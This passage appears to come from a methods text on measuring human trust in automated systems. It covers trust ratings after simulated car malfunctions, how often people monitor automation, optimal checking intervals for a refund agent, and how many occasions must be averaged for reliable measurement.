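In a driving-simulator experiment, 31 people rated their trust repeatedly during one automated motorway drive. For one group, the car malfunctioned halfway through, slowed down and stopped safely at the roadside. On a scale from 1 to 7, this group's average trust was 5.69 before the malfunction, 5.06 directly after it, and 5.74 at the next rating. The drop of 0.63 was about 13% of the distance from the baseline to the bottom of the scale, and the average recovered fully within one more overtaking manoeuvre. Without the middle rating, the researchers might have concluded that the malfunction had no effect on trust.

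Trust also fell slightly at the middle rating in the comparison group, whose car kept working, from 5.33 to 5.22. The researchers had used a longer questionnaire for that rating and suggested that the extra questions might have made people more critical. Subtracting this 0.11 from the malfunction group's drop leaves 0.52, which the malfunction itself may explain.

A small drop may also mean that the person expected the error. In a second experiment with 47 people, about half learned beforehand why the car might malfunction and experienced a safe stop during practice. Among people who experienced a malfunction in the main drive, trust fell from 5.75 to 5.67 with this preparation and from 5.60 to 5.13 without it. Everyone in the first experiment had also experienced a malfunction during practice, but without an explanation, and trust still fell. This suggests that the explanation mattered,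 although the two malfunction groups in the second experiment had only 11 and 12 people.

Mishler (2019), in *Whose Drive Is It Anyway?*, followed trust over a longer period. In a simulated automated car, 122 students each took seven drives, completing a 24-item trust questionnaire after a practice session and again after every drive. The fourth drive lasted three minutes and ended directly after the car met roadworks in its lane, while the others lasted five to six minutes. For one group, the car steered round the roadworks. For another, it issued a takeover request, a signal that the driver must take back control, about six seconds before it would have hit the roadworks. For the third, it drove on without warning. Half of the conditions were at night, but the lighting made no significant difference to trust.

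Trust rose over the first three drives. After the fourth, it was significantly lower in the groups with a takeover request or a failure than in the group without an error. It then rose again but levelled off over the last two drives, below its level after the third drive, before the roadworks. Mishler notes that it returned to its level after the practice session, before the first drive, so whether trust recovered depends on which baseline we use.

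Recovery was much slower than in the motorway experiment, possibly because the failure in Mishler's study was more serious and ended in a crash for most of the people who experienced it. The questions may also have contributed. Mishler asked participants to rate the system across all the drives together, so an error in one drive could still affect their answers after several good drives.

Mishler also compared the results with two earlier experiments in which takeover requests had not lowered trust. Participants in those experiments rated their trust before and after a drive with three requests, and they kept driving after the requests. Mishler suggests that they may have regained their trust before the second rating, in which case the loss and the recovery could have cancelled out.

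### Reactions that researchers leave out

Mishler's behavioural results cover only the fourth drive. Of the 42 people who received a takeover request, 41 avoided a crash, compared with 16 of the 42 whose car gave no warning. Among those who did not crash, the average reaction time was 3.20 seconds with a request and 4.05 without one.

Leaving out the 27 people who crashed makes the second group look faster than it was. When Mishler counted them as taking the longest possible time, 5.82 seconds, the averages became 3.26 and 5.15 seconds, and the gap between the groups more than doubled. Some of those who crashed may have trusted the car so much that they were slow to act, so leaving them out would remove the people whose trust most affected their behaviour.

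These reaction times also have no baseline. Participants had not needed to avoid a hazard themselves in the first three drives, so a slow reaction in the fourth could come from high trust, poor driving or inattention. They also faced no comparable emergency afterwards, so Mishler could track whether their ratings recovered but not whether their behaviour did.

### Differences between people

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the fall in trust after a wrong recommendation had a standard deviation of 4.2 to 4.6 points, about as large as the average fall. An average curve can therefore hide the difference between people who barely react and people who lose much more trust.

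In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021) tried to sort people by how their trust changed. Participants watched a prerecorded automated drive through ten intersections and rated their trust after each one. At some intersections, the car braked hard close to the stop line instead of slowing smoothly. Participants could press a key whenever they wanted to take over, but the recording carried on regardless.

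The researchers divided each record into three periods, covering the building of trust, the response to an error, and repair. For each of 138 participants, they extracted 12 features, including initial trust and the rate of change in each period. A clustering algorithm then sorted the participants into two groups, which the researchers called "confident" (102 people) and "skeptical" (36 people). The skeptical group began with less trust, lost it faster after an error, and still had less during the repair period.

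Liu and colleagues found that separate models for the two groups predicted trust ratings with about 30% less squared error than one model for everyone. Dividing people by age, gender or driving style improved prediction by 11% at most, and sometimes made it worse. The groups therefore seem useful for prediction, but they are weaker evidence that two types of people exist. The algorithm creates as many groups as the researcher requests, even if people vary continuously. The researchers compared two to six groups and chose two partly because that gave the clearest separation. They report that the groups differ significantly on all 12 features, but this is expected because they used those features to create the groups.

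The result is mainly a reason not to compare an individual supervisor with an average. A fall in trust that is large for a confident person may be ordinary for a sceptical one, so the supervisor's own baseline and her reactions to earlier errors are a better guide.

### Ratings that people can give at any time

A researcher who asks for a trust rating only after a whole drive can't tell which part of the drive changed the driver's trust. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task*, Dekarske, Bales and colleagues (2024) gave 65 students a slider that they could move whenever their trust changed. The students directed a robot arm that placed coloured blocks on a rack in a simulated space station. One algorithm placed every block correctly and the other placed half of them wrongly, and the screen showed which one was running.

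Participants watched 2,061 grasps, each measured from when the robot closed its gripper on one block until it closed it on the next, and moved the slider during 556 of them. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average change was a rise of 16.3 points with the reliable algorithm and a fall of 14.7 points with the unreliable one.

The timing of these ratings helps to show what caused them. In the first three grasps of each trial, participants were about seven times as likely to give a rating at any given moment after the robot had placed the block as before. In the fourth and last grasp, they were about ten times as likely. (These ratios are the exponentials of 1.97 and 2.34, the coefficients in the researchers' statistical model.) In a survey afterwards, 85% of answers about why trust had changed mentioned accuracy or the placement of the blocks, which fits the timing.

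However, people often wait before they rate. Most ratings came during the last of the four grasps in a trial, so some probably reflected all four. Participants also had only a few seconds between the earlier grasps, and some moved the slider before the robot had finished because they could see what it was about to do. A rating directly after an error is therefore good evidence that the error caused the change in rating, but a later rating could have several causes.

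The grasps without a rating are ambiguous too. A participant who left the slider alone might have felt no change in trust or been too busy to report one. This affects comparisons with experiments that require a rating every time. If every grasp without a rating meant no change, and people rated equally often under both algorithms, the average changes would shrink from about 15 points to about 4.

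### Ratings and behaviour

Most of what we know about the course of trust after an error comes from ratings, even in experiments that also recorded behaviour.

| Experiment | Trust ratings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Moray, according to Yang and colleagues | After every trial (1992) | Use of automatic or manual control, compared with trust and self-confidence (1994) |
| Motorway simulator experiments | Repeatedly during one drive | No behavioural measure of trust |
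| Mishler | After practice and each of seven drives | Crashes and reaction times in the fourth drive only |
| Yang and colleagues | After every trial | Answers before and after advice |
| Liu and colleagues | After every intersection | Key presses showing a wish to take over |
| Dekarske and colleagues | Whenever participants chose | Timing of the ratings, but no measure of reliance |

Someone with only behavioural records can't assume that the recovery times from these ratings apply to behaviour. Dekarske and colleagues point out that trust and decisions about reliance may change at different times, depending on the state of the task. The supervisor might stop worrying about the agent within a day but keep checking its payments for a month because her manager now expects it.

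### Choosing which errors to use

Researchers can stage an error or wait for a natural one. A staged error comes at a known time, after a baseline, and everyone sees the same thing. Its main drawback is a lack of realism, since a crash in a simulator hurts nobody. Natural errors have real consequences, but they tend to occur when the work is difficult, so someone who takes over may be responding to the difficulty as well as the error. People who check more also find more errors, so a supervisor who already distrusts the agent may find more than a trusting colleague does, even if the agent makes the same number for both. The researcher may then wrongly conclude that finding the errors caused her distrust.

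Even a staged error can have different consequences for different participants. In Mishler's failure condition, 16 people avoided the roadworks and 26 crashed. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that people lose more trust when an error does harm, so how participants reacted may have affected how much trust they lost.

A person's reaction to a single error may be unusual for them. Observing several errors gives more data, but experiencing the first may change how people react to the second. In one of Liu and colleagues' drives, the car braked badly at the sixth and tenth intersections, and the first error lowered trust much more than the second. In the motorway experiment with 31 people, trust recovered quickly after the first takeover request but continued to fall after the second. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the braking result concerns the drop in trust and the motorway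 result concerns its recovery. The last motorway rating also used the longer questionnaire, which may have contributed to the continued fall.

Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, gave each person four short simulated drives with a staged failure in each, in which the automated car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely. Half of the drives included a warning, and half had heavy traffic. The researchers varied the order and asked about trust after every drive. They report that trust fell over the session and that the presence of a warning influenced the ratings after each drive most strongly.

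This design works well for comparing failures with and without a warning, but less well for measuring one person's reaction to one failure. Every test drive contained a failure, so there are no ratings from an error-free drive to use as a baseline. The questionnaire before the session asked about automated driving in general, so it comes closer to measuring a person's readiness to trust such systems than their trust in this car. After the first drive, participants also had reason to expect another failure.

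Correa-Jullian and colleagues analysed data from 50 of their 72 participants. They excluded sessions with technical problems, including some in which switching the automation back on led to unplanned failures. Switching it back on may be a sign of recovered trust, so the exclusions could have removed some of the people who recovered fastest.

An early error leaves little time for a baseline, and trust may still be rising when it happens. If a person's trust would have risen from 5.0 to 5.4 without the error but stays at 5.0, the error has lowered her trust by 0.4 points even though her ratings show no fall. A comparison group without an error can reveal this. A late error leaves no time to observe recovery, and Liu and colleagues excluded one type of drive because its errors came only at the end. If researchers can choose when the error happens, it makes sense to wait until the baseline has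 levelled off and to leave at least as many occasions after the error as before it.

### False drops and false recoveries

A person's score can fall after an error even if the error had no effect on her. Any score from a few occasions depends partly on chance, so unusually high scores tend to be lower the next time and unusually low ones higher. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

For example, suppose the shop's supervisors leave 60% of refunds unchecked on average, the spread of their scores stays the same, and the correlation between one week's scores and the next is 0.5. A supervisor who left 80% unchecked last week will leave about 70% unchecked this week on average, even if nothing happens. If researchers chose her because of her high score and she then saw an error, they might blame the error for the whole 10-point fall. If they instead chose the people who reacted most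 strongly to an error and tested a way to restore their trust, they could credit it with some recovery that would have happened anyway. A longer baseline reduces the problem, and a comparison group selected in the same way lets researchers estimate what remains.

Takeovers can produce a false recovery in another way. While the supervisor works manually, she has no chance to rely on the agent or to take over from it again. For example, of 100 supervisors, 60 might leave 90% of their refunds to the agent and 40 might leave half, for an average of 74%. After an error, the 40 switch the agent off and the others carry on as before. Average reliance among those still using the agent is now 90%, so it seems to have risen. If the researcher counts the other 40 as leaving nothing to the agent, the average has fallen to 54%.

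To avoid this mistake, researchers need to keep everyone in the analysis and record when the agent was running. They can also measure how long each person waits before switching it back on. If someone hasn't switched it back on by the end of the study, researchers should record the time it had been off as a minimum wait instead of excluding that person.

An experimenter can avoid losing opportunities by returning everyone to automatic control after a takeover or, as Liu and colleagues did, by using a recording that keeps playing regardless of what the participant does. But participants then can't refuse to use the system again, and such a refusal may be the clearest sign that they no longer trust it.

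## Observing monitoring and steady reliance when nothing goes wrong

The refund agent usually makes no visible mistake. Its supervisor occasionally opens a payment record but lets most routine refunds through, whether or not she trusts the agent. Trust mainly affects how often she checks or steps in, which we can estimate only by observing many occasions.

### What a record without takeovers can rule out

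Suppose the supervisor lets the agent handle 100 quiet tasks and never takes over. Her observed takeover rate is 0%, but her true rate may be higher. If she takes over with probability *r* on each task, and the tasks are independent, the probability of seeing no takeover in 100 tasks is (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on her rate:

(1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 2.95%

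A supervisor with a true rate of 3% would have a 4.8% chance of producing this record, which is just low enough to rule out that rate. With a true rate of 2%, the chance would be 13%, which is too high to rule out that rate.

After *n* tasks without a takeover, the upper limit on the takeover rate is about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of 1% therefore takes about 300 such tasks, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000.

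In the earlier invented example, distrusting users take over on 3% of quiet tasks and trusting users on 1%. A run of 100 quiet tasks without a takeover is therefore 7.7 times as likely from a trusting user, and observing one lowers the probability of distrust from 50% to about 11%.

A few takeovers don't make the rate much clearer. If the supervisor takes over 4 times in 200 tasks, her observed rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%, which includes both the trusting and the distrusting rate. Checks are usually more frequent, so their rate is easier to estimate. If she opens the payment record in 30 of 100 cases, the interval runs from about 21% to 40%, and we could tell her apart from a colleague who opens it in 60 of 100. In a quiet period, a log of checks is usually more useful than a log of takeovers.

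### Hours, tasks or kilometres

The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison between two people. In an invented example, two drivers each use an automated car for ten hours and take back control six times.

| Unit of exposure | Motorway driver | City driver |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of automated driving | 10 | 10 |
| Kilometres | 1,100 | 300 |
| Junctions | 20 | 600 |
| Takeovers per hour | 0.6 | 0.6 |
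| Takeovers per 100 km | 0.5 | 2 |
| Takeovers per 100 junctions | 30 | 1 |

The two drivers look equally trusting when their monitoring is measured per hour. The city driver looks more distrustful when it is measured per kilometre, and the motorway driver looks more distrustful when it is measured per junction.

If drivers take over mainly because of junctions, researchers should measure takeovers per junction. A rate per hour works well for gaze, because a driver can look up at any moment, and a rate per task works well for an agent that handles separate cases. Researchers can test their choice of unit by comparing long and short days. If a person's trust is steady, her rate per unit should be about the same on both.

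A unit can also be too small. If the supervisor decides each morning whether to run the agent and then doesn't think about it again, 100 tasks spread over ten mornings contain ten decisions. The upper limit is then 26% of mornings, a much weaker conclusion than 3% of tasks.

### Continuous recording and time sampling

Monitoring has both a frequency and a duration, and the recording method determines which of the two a researcher can estimate. Suppose a driver looks at the road six times a minute for two seconds each time, or 20% of the time. An observer who notes every ten seconds whether she is looking at that instant will get close to 20% in the long run. An observer who instead notes whether she looked at all during each ten-second interval may record 100%. Neither observer can count her glances, because several may fall between two readings or within one interval.

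The first method, instantaneous sampling, takes little effort and works well for estimating a share of time. Half an hour yields 180 readings, which would be enough to estimate a share of 20% to within about 6 percentage points if the readings were independent. Readings taken close together usually aren't independent, so it is better to spread them over several days and different times of day.

Researchers need to record continuously when the behaviour is brief or when they want to link it to a particular moment. For this reason, *Explicit behaviors affected by driver's trust in a driving automation system* (2019) uses a continuous measure of trust itself, whereas an earlier experiment took a reading only every 25 seconds. Far fewer readings are enough to study how trust develops over months.

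The share of time people spend monitoring and how often they monitor can also lead to different conclusions. Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019), in *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, gave 30 drivers three simulated drives of about ten minutes. The car could not steer round stopped vehicles, so the drivers had to take over when one blocked their lane. In one drive the car gave no spoken message about the obstacle, in another it described the situation, and in the third it also suggested what to do. Meanwhile, the drivers searched for a letter Q among Os on a touchscreen. They earned a point for each Q they found and lost 15 points if they came too close to a stopped vehicle.

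The share of time that drivers spent watching the road differed between the conditions, but how often they looked at it did not. A researcher who had counted only glances would have found no effect on monitoring. The share of time also depends on more than trust, since a driver who expects a spoken warning has less need to watch for obstacles, whatever she thinks of the car's driving.

### Evidence that people monitor less as they trust more

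Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues (2016), in *Keep your scanners peeled*, tested whether gaze could be used to measure trust in automated driving. They tracked the eyes of 35 people doing a visually demanding task in a driving simulator while the car drove itself, and compared how often participants monitored the automation with how much they said they trusted it.

Participants who reported more trust tended to monitor less often. Increases in trust during the session also went with decreases in monitoring. The second result is more useful for following one person, since two people might monitor differently only because they have different habits of looking around.

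Hergeth and colleagues suggest that gaze is a more direct measure of trust than other behavioural measures. It also has a practical advantage, because it provides some information about a driver's monitoring throughout the drive, even if she never needs to take over. But 35 people are too few to establish how strongly gaze and trust are related. With a sample of that size, even a correlation of −0.4 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.65 to −0.08. The researchers say that inferring trust from gaze would require further refinement.

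Walker, Wang and colleagues, in *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*, likewise found that drivers who reported more trust monitored the road less. They tested whether adding electrodermal activity (changes in the skin's electrical properties that accompany arousal) would give a stronger measure of trust than gaze alone. The combination could help show whether a driver who looks away is relaxed or still tense.

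These experiments compared trust and gaze within a short period of use. *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour in Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (Large, Burnett and colleagues, 2019) observed 49 drivers on five consecutive days. Each day, the drivers made a simulated commute of about 30 minutes, including about 20 minutes on a dual carriageway where the car could drive itself. They could bring whatever they wanted to do on the way, but knew they might have to take back control. The researchers filmed them and coded the videos frame by frame.

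On Monday, the drivers spent about a third of the automated period looking at the road. By Friday, this had fallen below 20%, a statistically significant drop over the week. They spent most of the remaining time on phones, books and other things they had brought. Average trust began at 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, and ratings on the last three days were significantly higher than on the second day.

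On the fourth day, bad weather forced an emergency handover. The drivers had ten seconds to resume control, without the usual warning a minute beforehand. Their trust ratings did not fall that day or the next, and they watched the road less on Friday than on Monday or Wednesday. The researchers coded videos from only those three days for this comparison. A study that ended on Monday would have substantially overestimated how much these drivers would watch the road after a week of use.

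However, the average fall in monitoring and the average rise in trust don't establish that the drivers who monitored less were the same ones who came to trust more. People may have looked away more because they had got used to the simulator or had brought something more absorbing to read. Researchers would need to compare each driver's change in gaze with that driver's change in trust, as Hergeth and colleagues did within a single session.

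A quiet period can also change the trust that researchers are trying to measure. In Kraus and colleagues' *The more you know* (2019), trust recovered during error-free driving. If the supervisor checks half of her cases in the first week and a tenth in the fourth, her average for the month is a poor estimate of how often she checked in either week.

### Trust as reduced monitoring

In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) define trust as reduced monitoring of another agent's actions, rather than treating reduced monitoring only as a sign of trust. They object to the common practice in game theory of equating cooperation with trust, because people may cooperate for other reasons, even while watching each other closely.

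Their model uses repeated games in which two players choose to cooperate or defect in each round. A player must pay a cost to find out whether her partner really cooperated, much as a buyer may have to spend time finding out whether goods are genuine. The players can follow five strategies:

- Always cooperate, without checking.
- Always defect, without checking.
- Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move, and so has to check every round.
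- Trust-based cooperation, which starts like tit-for-tat but checks only occasionally once the partner has cooperated often enough. If a check reveals a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat for good.
- Trust-based defection, which cooperates until the partner is likely to have stopped checking and then defects.

In the main analysis, trust-based cooperators reach their threshold after three cooperative rounds and then check each round with a probability of 25%. Over 50 rounds with a cooperative partner, a trust-based cooperator checks about 15 times (3 + 0.25 × 47), while a tit-for-tat player checks 50 times. If mutual cooperation earns 1 point per round and each check deducts 0.25 points, the trust-based cooperator averages 0.93 points per round and the tit-for-tat player 0.75.

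A tit-for-tat player, a trust-based cooperator and an unconditional cooperator all cooperate in every round with a cooperative partner. An observer could tell them apart by recording their checks as well as their cooperation, but she would have to watch from the beginning, because trust in this model consists in checking at first and then checking less. A complete absence of checking is not trust, since even unconditional defectors never check.

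Telling a player who checks occasionally from one who never checks also takes a long record. A player who checks 25% of the time has less than a 5% chance of going 11 rounds without checking. For a player who checks 4% of the time, it takes 74 rounds for that chance to fall below 5%.

Perret and colleagues then let players copy strategies that earned more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, trust-based cooperation was the most successful strategy when each check reduced a player's payoff by an intermediate amount, and it increased cooperation overall. It was also common in the Stag Hunt, where the best response to a cooperative partner is to cooperate, but it hardly increased cooperation there unless players sometimes made mistakes, because unconditional cooperators could do equally well without checking. Trust and cooperation can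 therefore vary separately, and researchers could not see this if they defined one as the other.

This result is about idealised players and doesn't show that people follow such a rule. The researchers fixed the threshold and the later rate of checking in advance. They also assumed that players never regain lost trust, though many drivers in simulator experiments did. They do cite a repeated trust game experiment in which people checked less when information about their partner cost money, and less often in later rounds.

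Perret and colleagues propose measuring trust in AI by letting users pay to verify its advice. The price would have to stay constant, because the cited result implies that people check less when checking costs more, even if their opinion of the partner hasn't changed.

### Complacency and the best checking interval

If a system rarely fails and checking it takes a lot of effort, infrequent checks may be the best policy. For this reason, the engineering psychologists Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to how researchers used the word "complacency". *Complacency*, an Aerossurance article about safety investigations, quotes them as saying that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". In their view, researchers first have to work out how often an ideal operator would check, and can call someone complacent only if she checks less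 often than that.

For the refund agent, suppose a fault occasionally makes it apply the wrong rule, and that every refund afterwards is wrong until somebody checks. Let *f* be the probability that the fault begins on a given refund, *c* the cost of one check, and *L* the loss from each wrong refund. If the supervisor checks every *n* refunds, a fault runs for about *n*/2 refunds on average before she finds it. The expected cost per refund is:

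*c*/*n* + *fLn*/2

The first part falls as the checks become less frequent and the second part rises. Their sum is smallest when:

*n* = √(2*c*/(*fL*))

If the fault begins once in 10,000 refunds, a check costs £5 and each wrong refund costs £10, the best interval between checks is 100 refunds, at an expected cost of 10 pence per refund. Checking every 20 refunds would cost 26 pence per refund, mostly in staff time, and checking every 500 would cost the same, mostly in wrong refunds. If the fault were a quarter as frequent, the best interval would double to 200. If a check cost a quarter as much, or a wrong refund cost four times as much, it would halve to 50.

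Even a supervisor who follows the best policy will sometimes find a fault late. If she checks every 100 refunds, the average fault produces about 50 wrong refunds and costs about £500. An investigator who saw only this loss might call her complacent, although more frequent checks would cost the shop more in the long run.

Researchers can also use the formula in reverse, to estimate how reliable the supervisor thinks the agent is. If she checks every 50 refunds and wants to minimise expected cost, she must think the fault begins about once in 2,500 refunds, which is four times its true frequency. This would be evidence of too little trust. But if a check costs her £1.25 instead of £5, the same interval implies that she has estimated the fault rate correctly. Researchers cannot infer her trust from her checking rate without knowing what a check costs her and what she thinks a failure would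 cost.

The best policy also depends on the kind of failure. If mistakes are isolated, checking one refund reveals nothing about the next, so the supervisor should check a refund only if the expected loss exceeds the cost of the check. If each mistake loses £40 and each check costs £5, she should never check, whether the agent is wrong once in a hundred refunds or once in a thousand.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this approach to a flight simulation in which people handle several tasks, one of them automated. In this model, too, the best checking strategy is the same whatever the automation's reliability. People who used constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than the optimum, as the theory of complacency would predict. However, their monitoring became more efficient over time, when it should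 have become less efficient if growing complacency had caused their poor performance.

A calculated optimal rate of checking is valid only if its assumptions about costs are right, and real supervisors rarely know the failure rate. They may reasonably check more at first to estimate it, then check less as they gain evidence. A fall in monitoring may therefore reflect both rising trust and good judgement. To call it complacency, researchers have to show that the person now checks less than her evidence justifies.

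### When doing nothing isn't trust

Someone who leaves a system alone may trust it, but she may also be tired, acting out of habit or unable to do anything else. The same is true of people who let a coding agent run for hours without interrupting it. A longer record gives a more precise estimate of how often people intervene, but it doesn't show why they don't, so researchers need some additional observation.

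| Explanation | Additional observation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Offer a free choice between the system and an equally easy alternative | She knows how the system has been performing and still chooses it |
| Inattention | Ask without warning what the system has just done, and record checks through the shift | She can't answer, or her checks decline during a shift and recover after a break |
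| Habit | Remove the default, so that she has to choose a mode each day | Her use changes as soon as she has to choose |
| Lack of an alternative | Give her time and permission to do the work another way | She stops using the system when she can |

Asking people about the current situation is an established way to measure their awareness. In a technique that Petersen and colleagues describe, the experimenter freezes the task to ask these questions. Participants can't prepare for them, but the interruption disturbs their work. Petersen and colleagues instead asked drivers to rate their own awareness after each drive, which is less intrusive but relies on drivers knowing what they missed.

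A supervisor who can't answer such a question may still trust the agent, since trust gives her good reason to think about something else. The pattern of her attention is more informative. Grier and colleagues (2003) describe watching for rare signals as demanding and often stressful, and consider evidence that people miss signals because prolonged effort drains their capacity to attend. If the supervisor's checks decline every afternoon and recover every morning, fatigue is a better explanation than trust, which is unlikely to rise and fall on that schedule.

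Competing work can have a similar effect. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) conclude that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated one for people's attention. Researchers can therefore compare how often the same supervisor checks the agent on busy and slack days. If she checks much more often when she has time, her low rate on busy days mainly reflects her workload.

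To distinguish trust from habit or lack of an alternative, an observer needs to see what happens when the situation changes. Suppose a software update leaves the agent switched off, and the supervisor has to decide each morning whether to use it. If she keeps choosing it when manual work would be just as easy, that is better evidence of trust than the same number of days of using it when it started automatically. If processing the refunds manually would mean staying late, she may be choosing the agent only to avoid that.

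These observations all interrupt the quiet period that researchers want to study. A supervisor who has to answer questions about the agent may start watching it more closely, and one who has to choose a mode each day may start to wonder whether something is wrong with the agent. Researchers can limit this effect by making the observations on a few randomly chosen days and estimating the supervisor's usual rate of checking from the days before the first observation.

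## Deciding how many occasions to average over

A single day is a poor guide to how often the supervisor usually checks the agent's refunds, so the shop has to average over several days. How many it needs depends on how much her checking varies by chance and how much supervisors differ from one another. The calculation is simplest if we assume that her trust and her situation stay the same.

### Why averages repeat better than single acts

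Suppose, with invented figures, that the long-run rate of checking varies between the shop's supervisors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each supervisor's rate also varies from day to day, with a standard deviation of 20 points, for reasons unrelated to trust, such as a run of odd-looking claims or a bad night's sleep.

If one supervisor checks 40% of refunds in the long run and her colleague checks 50%, the first has a 36% chance of checking a larger share than the second on any given day. If the shop compares their averages over 16 days, the chance of ranking them wrongly falls to 8%. Chance influences raise the rate on some days and lower it on others, so they largely cancel in the average, while the lasting difference of 10 points remains.

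Seymour Epstein made this argument in 1979, after personality psychologists had spent a decade debating whether people behave consistently. He showed that measures of several kinds of response become more reliable as researchers average over more occasions. In 1983, Rushton, Brainerd and Pressley extended the principle to averages over judges, tasks and items of behaviour. That year, Epstein warned that inappropriate aggregation can lose information and even make a measure less reliable. For example, a score that added a supervisor's checks to her quick approvals would mix signs of distrust with signs of trust.

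Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, showed how large the effect of averaging can be. For six weeks, 42 students wore watches with alarms that went off at two random times a day. Each time, they rated how they felt and how physically active they were at that moment. The researchers collected 3,512 reports, about 84 per student.

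Students' average physical activity in the first three weeks correlated at 0.58 with their average in the next three. After correcting for measurement error, Diener and Larsen estimated that single occasions would correlate at about 0.08. That may be too high for a single report, because their figure matches a calculation based on 21 days rather than 42 reports. Using 42 reports gives about 0.04.

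Averaging helped some responses much more than others. Ratings of life satisfaction were so steady that a single occasion would have been enough. Students' wish for company correlated at only 0.34 between the two halves of the study, even after three weeks of averaging.

A person's behaviour can vary greatly while her average hardly changes. Fleeson's *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* describes studies in which people rated their own behaviour several times a day. A typical person's behaviour varied more from one occasion to another than people's averages differed from each other. Even so, people's averages for one week correlated at about 0.9 with their averages for another.

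Such averages also correlate with how people describe themselves in general. Fleeson and Gallagher (2009), in *The Implications of Big-Five Standing for the Distribution of Trait Manifestation*, combined 15 studies with more than 20,000 reports of current behaviour. Scores on ordinary personality questionnaires correlated at 0.42 to 0.56 with people's average behaviour. These correlations are substantial, but the scores accounted for only 18% to 31% of the variation in average behaviour. *Is a Trait Really the Mean of States?* found similar correlations, from 0.39 to 0.64, and concluded that questionnaires and averaged reports do not measure quite the same thing.

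All these studies relied on self-reports, so some of the stability could come from how a person uses a rating scale. Diener and Larsen tested this for positive feelings. When they removed the influence of response habits, the correlation between the two halves fell only from 0.79 to 0.76. A log of checks avoids this problem, though it has others.

Averaging doesn't make a single act much easier to predict. In the invented example, a supervisor's average over 16 days would correlate at 0.40 with whether she checks on one later day. Even knowing her long-run rate exactly would raise the correlation only to 0.45. To predict whether she will check tomorrow's largest refund, the shop needs more information about tomorrow.

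### The Spearman–Brown formula

The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that reflects lasting differences between people rather than chance. For a single day in the example, it is 10²/(10² + 20²), or 0.2. We would also expect supervisors' scores on two separate days to correlate at 0.2.

Averaging over *n* independent days leaves the variance between people unchanged and divides the chance variance by *n*. If *r* is the correlation between single days, the reliability of the average is:

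*R* = *nr*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. With *r* = 0.2 and *n* = 16, it gives 3.2/4, or 0.8, which many researchers treat as the standard for a good measure.

| Days averaged | Reliability when single days correlate at 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.80 |
| 36 | 0.90 |

The first few days help most. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 takes 20 more days, longer than it took to reach 0.8.

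To find the number of days needed for a chosen reliability, we can rearrange the formula:

*n* = [*R*/(1 − *R*)] × [(1 − *r*)/*r*]

For a reliability of 0.8, the first part is 4. The shop then needs 36 days if single days correlate at 0.1, but only 4 if they correlate at 0.5.

The same formula works for acts that either happen or don't. In the earlier takeover example, distrusting users took over after 80% of visible errors and trusting users after 30%. On quiet tasks, the rates were 3% and 1%. If half of the users are distrusting, a user's responses to two errors correlate at about 0.25, and her responses to two quiet tasks at about 0.005. A reliability of 0.8 therefore requires averaging over 12 errors or 780 quiet tasks. A researcher could rarely average over 12 errors, because a user who has seen that many probably no longer trusts the system as she did at first.

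Low reliability also makes the relationships between trust and other variables look weaker than they are. If supervisors' long-run checking correlates at 0.5 with the number of wrong refunds they catch, a researcher who records one day of checking would expect a correlation of only 0.22. If she averaged over enough days to reach a reliability of 0.8, she would expect 0.45.

Reliability depends on how much the people in the group differ, as well as on the measure. If the supervisors' long-run rates had a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 10, the shop would need 64 days to reach 0.8, because the supervisors would be harder to tell apart. Its estimate for each supervisor would be no less precise than before.

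For a decision about one person, the margin of error is more useful than the reliability. An average over 16 independent days has a standard error of 20/√16, or 5 points, so the 95% interval extends about 10 points either side. If the supervisor checked 40% of refunds, her long-run rate is probably between 30% and 50%. That range may be too wide to decide whether she needs more training, even though a reliability of 0.8 is good enough for most comparisons across a group.

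Diener and Larsen point out that studies that average over different numbers of occasions are hard to compare. If single days correlate at 0.2, averages over 5 days correlate at 0.56 and averages over 50 days at 0.93, although the people are equally stable. Anyone who reports the reliability of an average should therefore report how many occasions it covers.

### When neighbouring days resemble each other

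The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that chance deviations on one day are unrelated to those on the next, which is often false. A cold or a backlog of claims may last all week, so a supervisor who checks less than usual on Monday will probably check less on Tuesday too.

The lag-one autocorrelation, *ρ*, is the correlation between the chance deviation on one day and on the next. If it is 0.5 and fades steadily, half of Monday's deviation remains on Tuesday on average, a quarter on Wednesday and an eighth on Thursday. Each day then overlaps with the days before and after it, which multiplies the chance variance of a long average by:

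1 + 2(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 3

For any value of *ρ*, this factor is (1 + *ρ*)/(1 − *ρ*). Dividing the number of days by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent days that would give an equally precise average:

*n*ₑ ≈ *n*(1 − *ρ*)/(1 + *ρ*)

With *ρ* = 0.5, each day counts for about a third of an independent one. The shop therefore needs about 48 consecutive days instead of 16 to reach a reliability of 0.8.

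| Correlation between distant days | Days needed if *ρ* = 0 | Days needed if *ρ* = 0.3 | Days needed if *ρ* = 0.5 |
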